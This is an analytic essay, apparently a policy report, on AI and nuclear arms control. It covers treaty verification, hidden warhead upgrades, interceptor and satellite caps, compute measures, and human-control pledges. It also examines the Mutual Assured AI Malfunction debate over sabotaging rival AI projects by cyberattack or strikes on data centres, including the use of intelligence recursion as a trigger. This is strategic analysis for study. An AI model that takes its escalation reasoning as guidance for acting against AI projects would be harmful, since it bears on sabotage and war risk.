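Inspecting the software itself would also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring has to be open enough to expose cheating but not so open that it exposes weaknesses. A rival that counts the warheads on a missile learns little about how to destroy it. But a navy that obtained a rival's submarine-detection model could test recordings of its own submarines against the model until it learned how to avoid detection.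 States are therefore likely to refuse the inspections that a limit on military software would need.

### Upgrades that a treaty cannot see

A better guidance or fuzing system can make a warhead far more dangerous without changing how a treaty counts it. The chance that a warhead destroys a silo is roughly:

chance = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *m* is the typical miss distance (half of the warheads land closer than this). If a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of success, reducing its miss distance by 29 per cent raises the chance to 96 per cent. In the example of 400 silos, 400 improved warheads would leave about 16 missiles intact, the same number as 800 of the old ones, but inspectors would still count only 400 warheads.

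This has happened without AI. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that a new fuze on American submarine warheads had roughly tripled the ability of the country's ballistic missiles to destroy hardened targets. New START counted each of those warheads as one before and after the change, and the treaty survived. Arms control can therefore survive hidden improvements if they come slowly. The United States took years to fit the new fuzes, but it could install better software across a whole force in days.

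AI may add little to the accuracy of a ballistic missile, which depends mostly on its instruments and on maps of the Earth's gravity. It could help much more with finding mobile launchers, but that improvement would not show up in a count of warheads.

### The side that expects to win

A country that expects to lead in a technology has less reason to accept limits on it. The closest precedent involves missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was ahead in developing them when it began arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1969. Each government proposed a ban on terms the other would not accept, and their 1972 agreement did not limit the technology. Within a few years the Soviet Union had put several warheads on missiles larger than the American ones, and American planners began to fear that these could destroy their silos. Henry Kissinger, who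 had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

Countries could easily make the same mistake with AI, because a lead is valuable and hard to measure. Pruet and colleagues describe a leading country that can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. They point out that AI's economic benefits give that country a motive to keep its lead even without a military reason. Trump insists that the United States leads China and will stay ahead.

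A government that values leading at +10, parity at 0 and falling behind at −30 should prefer parity unless it puts its chance of leading above 75 per cent. If two such governments are each 80 per cent confident of leading, both will refuse limits, although at least one must be wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect such disagreements because measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and each side may judge the balance differently. Better public tests of military AI could make agreement easier if they lowered the confidence of the side that was wrong, but harder if they showed a government that it really was ahead.

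### Long terms and early exits

A long treaty can lock in a military balance that one side later finds intolerable. States have usually dealt with this risk by including a right to withdraw.

| Agreement | Term | Notice needed to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited, with a review every five years | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
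| SALT I interim agreement on offensive weapons, 1972 | Five years | Six months | It expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | It expired in 2026 |

The modern nuclear treaties let a country leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A long treaty term therefore does not prevent a state from leaving if it discovers a dangerous AI breakthrough. But leaving ends every limit at once, including those that still suit both sides. Withdrawal also does little about a secret breakthrough, since the country that made it has no reason to leave and its rival may not know that it should.

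### Weapons, sensors and shields

New START limited offensive weapons but placed almost no limits on the sensors and interceptors that could defeat them. In the formula from the discussion of China, *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*), the treaty capped the number of warheads (*N*) but barely constrained the share that survives (*p*) or the share that missile defences stop (*d*). Its preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are related, but its only notable restriction on missile defence was a ban on converting launchers to hold interceptors. As AI improves tracking and interception, a cap on warheads alone becomes less reassuring.

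The United States and the Soviet Union did limit both in 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each 200 interceptor launchers at two sites, which they later cut to 100 at one. They also tried to provide for future technology by agreeing to discuss specific limits on any defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

That clause postponed the argument until 1985, when the Reagan administration, which wanted a missile shield in space, decided that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such defences there. Leading senators and several of the treaty's negotiators disagreed, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993. A clause on future AI would probably be even harder to apply, because a better model may run on the same radar as the old one, whereas a laser weapon at least looks different from an interceptor missile.

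The treaty's rules on radars worked better. They allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Siberia. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that this broke the treaty, and later dismantled the radar. The United States could see where the radar stood and which way it faced years before it was ready for use, without needing to know anything about its software.

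### Shorter terms and scheduled reviews

A shorter treaty is less likely to outlast the assumptions behind it. The table shows the probability that the limits remain acceptable to both parties, for different yearly chances that AI or some other change makes them unacceptable to one party.

| Yearly chance of an unacceptable shift | Still acceptable after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
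|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A short treaty term is less useful to planners, who need the forecast most for weapons that take more than a decade to build. It also requires more frequent negotiations. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force. If its successor lasted three years, negotiators working at that pace would have to start on the next treaty after 14 months to avoid a gap.

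A rolling term would avoid part of this problem. The parties could begin with five years and add another each year unless one of them objected, so planners would always have at least four years' warning. But senators may dislike automatic renewal because they would vote on the treaty only once, and a government could seek concessions each year by threatening to object.

Perry World House's argument that militaries adopt AI slowly supports a term of about five years, but it is less convincing for software that improves sensors a country already owns.

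Scheduled reviews let the parties to a treaty change some limits without abandoning the rest. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider "technical and scientific developments". New START let either side raise the question of a new kind of weapon in a joint commission that normally met twice a year. In 2019 Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors and brought it under the treaty, which already covered the long-range missile that carries it. Russia did not accept that the treaty covered the Poseidon torpedo or the Burevestnik cruise missile. This suggests that reviews work when a new weapon fits an existing category but work badly when one side would have to accept a new restriction.

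The parties could also agree on events that trigger an early review, such as one side launching its hundredth radar satellite. Both sides would have to be able to observe these events, so a secret test score would not qualify.

### Limits on interceptors and satellites

The Krasnoyarsk case supports limiting hardware that is large, visible and slow to build. Orbital interceptors are a good candidate because other countries can track the satellites that carry them. In the Congressional Budget Office's design, 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles at once. A cap of about 2,300 would allow the United States to engage three, which might still be useful against North Korea. If American factories could build 1,500 satellites a year, expanding from the cap to the full design would take more than three and a half years, giving China time to respond however much the satellites' software improved.

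The United States would make the largest concession, because it would have to keep its shield in space permanently small. It would want something in return, such as a cap on Chinese silos. Verification would also be complicated, because an interceptor might be mistaken for a communications satellite. The parties would therefore need inspections before launch or rules on how satellites may manoeuvre.

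Limits on radar satellites would reduce how often a rival could look for mobile launchers. If 60 satellites photograph an area every ten minutes, 10 similar satellites would do so about once an hour, giving a launcher six times as long to move between images. But armed forces use the same satellites to follow ships and tanks, and a treaty would also have to account for the radar images that private companies sell. Better AI would extract more information from each image, so the parties would need to review the limits regularly.

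This approach protects mobile launchers better than submarines. Seabed hydrophones and small underwater drones are hard to count, and no navy is likely to show a rival where its sensors are.

### AI as an inspector's assistant

Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements. AI can already search satellite images for new silos, unusual traffic at a missile base or construction at a warhead factory. It could also compare a country's declarations with years of images and find contradictions that human analysts had missed.

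An alert from an AI system is only a reason to look more closely, and the number of inspections is limited. Suppose a system checks 2,000 sites every month, or 24,000 checks a year. If 1 per cent of those checks raise a false alarm, it produces 240 false alarms a year, while New START allowed 18 inspections a year. The rate would have to fall to 0.075 per cent to reduce the false alarms to 18. Human analysts could dismiss many of the alerts first, but a government that acted too readily on the rest would make accusations it could not prove. A rival that understood the system could also learn to hide from it, or set off false alarms until the inspectors stopped trusting it.

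Monitoring can also help an attacker, because a system that counts mobile launchers every hour also reveals where they are every hour, the information needed for a first strike. The START I treaty of 1991 addressed this risk. On request, and only a few times a year, a country had to display the mobile launchers at a chosen base in the open, so that its rival's satellites could count them but not follow them afterwards. A new treaty could let AI count launchers on agreed days and ban continuous tracking. The ban would be nearly impossible to verify, though a cap on radar satellites would make it easier to keep.

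### Measuring computing power

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of the AI resources available to a country. National Inference Compute is the rate at which the country can steadily produce useful output from AI models of a given quality. This could be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models generate. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long it takes for computing capacity to be ready after a government decides to use it for a national purpose.

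The second measure matters because the country with more computing power may not be able to use it in a crisis. Suppose country A can produce 100 units of AI output but needs 60 days to redirect 20 of them from private companies to its armed forces. Country B can produce only 40 units but can redirect 30 of them within five days. In a month-long crisis, B would have 30 extra units for most of it, and A would have none.

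Under the proposal, governments would track data-centre output and mobilisation time, but neither figure would make a good treaty limit as it stands. Satellites can detect data centres and their power supplies, but a data centre's output also depends on its software. If better software doubled the output of each chip every year, a country that kept the same chips for five years would end up with 32 times the output. Mobilisation time depends on laws, contracts and secure connections that outsiders can hardly observe. A government that published a very short mobilisation time might reassure its own public but alarm its rivals, because the ability to mobilise quickly is also a preparation for war.

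Exchanging estimates of computing capacity could still be useful, much as New START's data exchanges were useful apart from the treaty's limits. If Washington and Beijing each knew roughly how much computing the other could mobilise, they would be less likely to plan against a lead their rival didn't have. Checks built into AI chips might eventually make these estimates easier to trust.

### Two plans for a way forward

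Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in their June 2026 paper that diplomats cannot solve these problems alone. They ask AI researchers to define which military capabilities are dangerous, design tests that several countries can carry out together, and work out which code, training data and records inspectors could see without learning too much. They also want research on how AI systems built by adversaries could cooperate.

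Their most specific idea is to limit computing only in military AI, which would leave civilian companies alone. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Defence contractors are already adapting commercial models, so most of the computing behind a military system may have been done before any armed force was involved, and the limit would not cover it.

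Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge a precedent that counts against them, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the large number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All three apply to AI, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Until verification improves, they favour measures that build confidence through openness, and meetings modelled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

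In November 2026, Perry World House launched a project to find near-term and longer-term diplomatic agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Its central proposal is to use the existing interest in managing AI, where governments have made modest progress while traditional arms control has stalled, to advance nuclear risk reduction. The project aims to design measures that China could accept from the start and that could survive a change of US leadership.

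The project also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. Much of the AI that armed forces use comes from private companies, whose standards and testing methods are partly public. An agreement could refer to those standards without requiring governments to reveal classified programmes. This would work for general reliability, such as how often a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, but it would not reveal how well a navy's adapted version finds submarines. The project is therefore more likely to produce rules about how armed forces test and use AI than limits on the size of nuclear forces. Perry World House also accepts that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, which may delay even modest rules.

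The Arms Control Association proposes a freeze in which the five recognised nuclear powers would stop enlarging their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and would promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. The United States and Russia would return to talks on a successor to New START. SALT I is an encouraging precedent, since both sides kept to its limits after it expired. But satellites can count silos much more easily than warheads inside missiles, so the promise not to add warheads would depend heavily on trust. China would have to decide whether loading a missile into an empty silo counts as growth, and it would be freezing its forces far below the American and Russian level.

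Washington and Moscow could restart their twice-yearly data exchanges without agreeing on any of this. They already have the formats and communication channels. The figures would be less reliable without inspections and would not cover software, but planners on both sides would again have official numbers to compare with their own estimates.

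## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the incentive to strike early

A government that cannot persuade a rival to accept limits by treaty may try to impose them by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this with AI. They argue that if a country tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage its AI projects, and that this prospect can deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they published the paper in March 2025.

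### Sabotage as a deterrent

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, perhaps including some that would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Those rivals could not rely on a promise not to use them. If the state lost control of the system, every country would be in danger, including its allies. Either prospect gives other governments a reason to stop the project.

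*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that major powers also have the means to stop a rival's AI project. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that mutual threats of sabotage may therefore arise by default, without any treaty.

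The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort. Each step is a warning to the rival to stop before the next one. To keep this stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their ladders in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States also have to see enough of each other's work to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs consumer services, and they can't protect their AI projects so heavily that sabotage would no longer work.

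The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia all have them. Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more.

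### When a lagging state gains by attacking

MAIM is an attempt to manage an old problem. A state that is falling behind may prefer to act while it still can. It gains by acting early if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival will achieve a decisive lead, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *C* is the loss from acting, including from retaliation. Suppose *L* is 100, and *C* is 5 for a covert cyberattack and 30 for a missile strike on a data centre. For now, assume either would stop the rival.

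| Chance of a decisive rival lead | Expected loss from doing nothing | Covert cyberattack (cost 5) | Missile strike (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 10% | 10 | Attack | Hold back |
| 50% | 50 | Attack | Attack |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), includes views that differ by decades on when such AI will exist. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Neither recommends an attack, but a leader could easily choose the bottom row if they believed Brundage or the top row if they believed Kreps.

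The cost of acting is almost as uncertain. Suppose the missile strike's cost of 30 consists of 10 for conventional retaliation and 20 for a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent, the strike would cost 60, and the state should hold back even in the bottom row. And if an attack had only an even chance of stopping the rival, the probability needed to justify it would double, from 5 to 10 per cent for the cyberattack and from 30 to 60 per cent for the missile strike at its original cost of 30.

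Governments can also overestimate the loss. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and explored whether the Soviet Union would co-operate. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States has now lived with a nuclear-armed China for more than 60 years, with far less harm than a war might have caused.

### What better information is worth

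The calculation so far treats the choice as now or never. A state can also wait, watch the rival and attack only if it sees a decisive lead approaching. The expected cost of waiting is:

*p* × [*m* × *L* + (1 − *m*) × *C*] + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

The new terms are *m*, the chance that a real threat goes unnoticed until it is too late, and *f*, the chance of a false alarm that leads to a needless attack. The table uses the cyberattack from the middle row, with a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead. Attacking at once means a loss of 5.

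| Chance of missing a real threat | Chance of a false alarm | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.5 | Wait |
| 30% | 20% | 4.3 | Wait |
| 60% | 20% | 7.1 | Attack now |

With perfect warning, a state's expected losses from waiting are a tenth of those from attacking now, because nine times out of ten it never has to attack. Waiting remains the better choice even with rather poor intelligence, until the chance of missing a real threat rises above about 38 per cent.

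Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases, which differ in how much warning a state can expect. In one, AI's benefits grow gradually as countries put more resources into it. The lagging state can see the gap widen and respond, and it would lose more by attacking than by living with the gap. In the other, a modest increase in resources brings an abrupt jump in ability and a decisive lead. The lagging state may have no warning, so it is likely to miss the threat, and an early attack looks more attractive. A government that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to pre-empt, even if it is wrong.

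Gradual improvement in AI planning could have an abrupt effect. Pruet and colleagues consider military traps, moves that look attractive until their consequences appear several decisions later. Suppose a planner must look 12 decisions ahead to see a trap. Improving from 8 decisions to 11 leaves the trap hidden, but going from 11 to 12 lets a state avoid it, or set it for an opponent who still can't see it. An outsider who measured only average ability would notice nothing unusual when the advantage appeared.

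They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity and best fits events in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in encryption that they disclosed in December, and foreign governments had no obvious way to anticipate them. However, the surprise was limited to one field and gave nobody general military dominance. A lagging state facing spiky AI has a strong reason to repair the affected systems quickly and a much weaker reason to attack data centres.

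### Drawing a line that a rival can recognise

A threat deters only if the rival knows what would trigger it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can define the trigger for a technology nobody has built. A model may improve for years without crossing an obvious threshold, and armed forces would still have to put it to use. Lonergan expects states to find it easier to deter particular uses of military AI than its development.

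Hendrycks and Khoja name a trigger, an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people. They add that a threat can work even when the threshold for carrying it out is vague. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

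That example is of limited help because a recursion, unlike a power cut, would take place inside a company's data centre, where outsiders might not notice it. It would also be the last stage of a gradual change. METR's assessment of October 2026 found that AI had probably already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic while people still directed the work. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge when those people had stopped making the important decisions. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could then produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if they could see more of each other's work.

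Deterrence also requires that a country be better off if it complies. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that giving up an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if the country continued, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less alarming methods. They add that if the country protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile.

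The last inference is dangerous because AI companies have good reasons to improve their security that have nothing to do with world domination. Criminals and foreign spies want to steal their models. A rival that mistook ordinary security for proof of hostility could attack a country that was only trying to prevent theft. China's missile silos create the same ambiguity.

### What rivals can see and what they can reach

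MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM assumes states can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often could not. Governments can count chips and watch data centres, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data also drive progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than comparable American ones. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing towards superintelligence.

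Arnold also describes how the fear of sabotage could reinforce itself once either side seems close to success. This is Schelling's burglar and homeowner again, except that here neither can see whether the other has a gun. The threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to understate their progress, and spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its models.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is correct, but the second depends on inspectors having something reliable to measure. Methods for verifying how a country uses its computing power are still at an early stage.

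Even a state that knows what to stop may lack a good target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the computing needed for a given result, and that developers are learning to train models across many sites. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that needs a million-chip data centre today would need about 31,000 chips in five years, which a developer could split among several ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They do not expect it to last for decades.

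The less escalatory options may disappear first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may find and repair software weaknesses so well that cyberattacks on major AI projects stop working. A state could then carry out its threat only with missiles, which it might fire at the wrong data centre, at the risk of nuclear war. In the earlier example, a government that lost the option of a cyberattack, with its loss of 5, would have to choose between a strike with a loss of 30 and no attack at all. It would attack less often, but any attack would be far more dangerous.

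Covert sabotage risks escalation because a victim that cannot identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the prospect of losing the project is already a deterrent. That may be true before an attack, but it does not remove the risk of mistaken retaliation afterwards. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or software errors, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake a breakdown for an attack.

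### Whether a lead would be decisive at all

Several critics think a country is unlikely to gain a large enough lead in AI to dominate its rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in related work with Oscar Delaney, Wildeford doubts that either the United States or China could pull far enough ahead, since they are probably only months apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI abilities as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's models, and AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from doing so.

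James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that even a large lead in AI would end nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target. The weaker side can keep its command systems off the internet, add decoys, randomize movements or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Weisiger goes further, arguing that even a nuclear monopoly would not let a country impose its will everywhere, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks leaders who accept this should rarely see a reason for preventive war.

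Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that governments cannot stake their survival on the hope that it won't. Most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. But a small chance of disaster does not justify every response, and at a probability of 1 per cent, the figures in the table do not justify even a covert cyberattack.

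The sceptics have the stronger argument about nuclear weapons. Fearon's countermeasures are cheap compared with the attack they would defeat, although some would take years to put in place. Their argument does less to prevent an early attack, because a government acts on its own estimate of the risk. Karl Mueller, also writing for RAND, stresses that beliefs about AI matter for stability even when they are wrong. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, MAIM works only if leaders already think that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and those beliefs also make an early attack look worthwhile.

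### When uncertainty restrains and when it provokes

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty can keep the peace. No state can be confident of winning, because none knows what the next generation of AI will do, what its rivals have, or how new weapons will perform in a real war. A state also cannot be sure of its own defences. When investigators discovered the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon in 2023, the hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Drexler expects more research to create new uncertainties as fast as it removes old ones.

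This is a good argument about the leading country. Suppose it would gain 50 by dominating its rivals and lose 500 if the attempt failed and ended in a major war. It should try only if it is more than 91 per cent sure of success. The uncertainties Drexler describes would probably keep its confidence below that level indefinitely.

The lagging state needs much less certainty to act. With the figures used earlier, a 5 per cent chance of a decisive rival lead was enough to justify a covert cyberattack, and a 30 per cent chance was enough for a missile strike. If both governments put the chance at 50 per cent, the leader would be too unsure to attempt domination, but the lagging state would be worried enough to launch a missile strike on a data centre. The lagging state would have less to fear if it knew how cautious the leader was, but it cannot check.

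Uncertainty therefore discourages a state from gambling if it expects to notice in time when the balance turns against it, but encourages a state to attack if it thinks it is already behind and expects any warning to come too late. Secret projects and sudden jumps make an attack more likely than gradual, visible progress does, even if the average pace of AI is the same.

Kreps starts from similar premises but would shorten the uncertain period before AGI by developing it faster and more openly. Kreps's reason is that uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Brundage objects that haste already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Drexler's objection is more serious for nuclear planners, because greater clarity might convince one side that it was losing. Openness therefore helps most when it shows that rivals are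 close together. If it shows one pulling away, the other might become desperate enough to explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere, which could destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres around without directly killing anyone on the ground.

### Long-range plans under a threat of sabotage

If MAIM worked, it would make some forecasts more reliable. Slower progress at the frontier of AI would give planners more time before a new detection method or interceptor appeared. In the earlier comparison, long-lived weapons were the better purchase as long as their yearly chance of obsolescence stayed below about 2.5 per cent. If MAIM reduced that chance from 4 per cent to 2, they would become the better purchase again.

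But a weapon can outlast the restraint, and a submarine planner could infer very little about the next 30 years from ten calm ones. Suppose the yearly chance of a platform becoming obsolete stays at 2 per cent for ten years, then rises to 6 per cent when the arrangement breaks down. A platform built to serve 40 years would have about a 13 per cent chance of remaining useful throughout, compared with 45 per cent if the restraint had lasted.

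Sabotage would also make programmes that rely on AI harder to schedule. An obvious target is the "AI Factory for Defense Science" proposed by Generous and colleagues, where AI agents would search for military breakthroughs. Suppose such a facility was expected to develop a missile in six years instead of twelve, with a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that causes a two-year delay. The chance of at least one attack before the missile was finished would be 47 per cent. The programme would probably still take less than twelve years, but the air force could not safely retire the existing missile on the planned date. It would have to pay for a second facility or keep the old missile in service for longer.

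To maintain a credible threat to disrupt foreign AI projects, a state must pay for spies, cyber specialists and regular renewal of its access, because companies change their software and fix old weaknesses. A two-year budget process is badly suited to this work. The state would also need secure nuclear forces to deter the victim from retaliating, so MAIM is no reason to spend less on submarines or silos. It might even increase demand for warheads if military planners began treating large data centres as nuclear targets.

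Some RAND researchers would spend the money on resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

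In the formula, resilience reduces the loss that a rival's lead would cause. If the loss fell from 100 to 30, the probability needed to justify a cyberattack would rise from 5 to 17 per cent, and a missile strike at a cost of 30 would never be worthwhile. Planners can also build resilience without knowing whether AI will advance gradually or abruptly, by spreading out command systems, stocking spare chips and keeping several ways to retaliate. However, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them. A government that protected its data centres could wait longer in a crisis, but a rival that relied on being able to sabotage them might attack before the protection was complete.

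## Human-control pledges and verifiable limits on AI computing

A government is less likely to attack early if it has some assurance about how a rival will use AI, or how powerful that AI can become. So far, nuclear powers have mainly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, a promise outsiders cannot check. Researchers have proposed AI chips that would let states verify how much AI a rival is developing, but the full system does not exist yet.

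### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a July 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Horowitz lists these four countries as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. The list omits Russia, which has the largest arsenal, as well as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

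The United States and China have resumed talks on AI under President Trump. Officials held a first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

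US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let the US and China promptly warn each other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

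After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, but it is also vaguer. A commander who launched a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets might comply with it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

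The talks have not ended the competition over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a human-control pledge leaves out

The decision to launch comes near the end of a long process, and AI could influence every earlier step. The table compares the 2024 statement with American policy from 2022, which promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

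| Step | Possible use of AI | Biden–Xi statement | US policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rival's submarines and mobile launchers | Searching sonar recordings and radar images | Not covered | Not covered |
| Warning of an attack | Recognising missile launches | Not covered | A person must be involved |
| Advising the leader | Comparing possible responses | Not covered | A person must be involved |
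| Deciding to launch | Choosing whether to fire | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Carrying out the order | Passing it to submarines and missile crews | Not covered | A person must be involved |

Neither text limits the search for a rival's weapons, which is the use of AI that most directly threatens a second strike.

It can also be hard to say whether a person is in control. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, it would alert the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody responded, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Officers would still have been involved, but a machine would have given them the authority to launch.

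A person can also be in the loop and contribute very little. Psychologists call people's tendency to trust machines too much "automation bias". Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in a monitoring task and found that participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. The aided participants missed events the computer had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

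Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year. A careful officer who catches 99 per cent of false alarms would let one through every 100 years on average. An officer who trusts the system and catches only 80 per cent would let one through every five years. If AI cut false alarms to one every ten years but the trusting officer still caught only 80 per cent, one would get through every 50 years, twice as often as with the older system and the careful officer. All three arrangements would satisfy a human-control pledge, because an officer reviews the alarms in each.

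AI could also make a warning system safer, because recognising a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers have to use simulated attacks and cannot be sure how the system would respond to a real one or to an unfamiliar false alarm.

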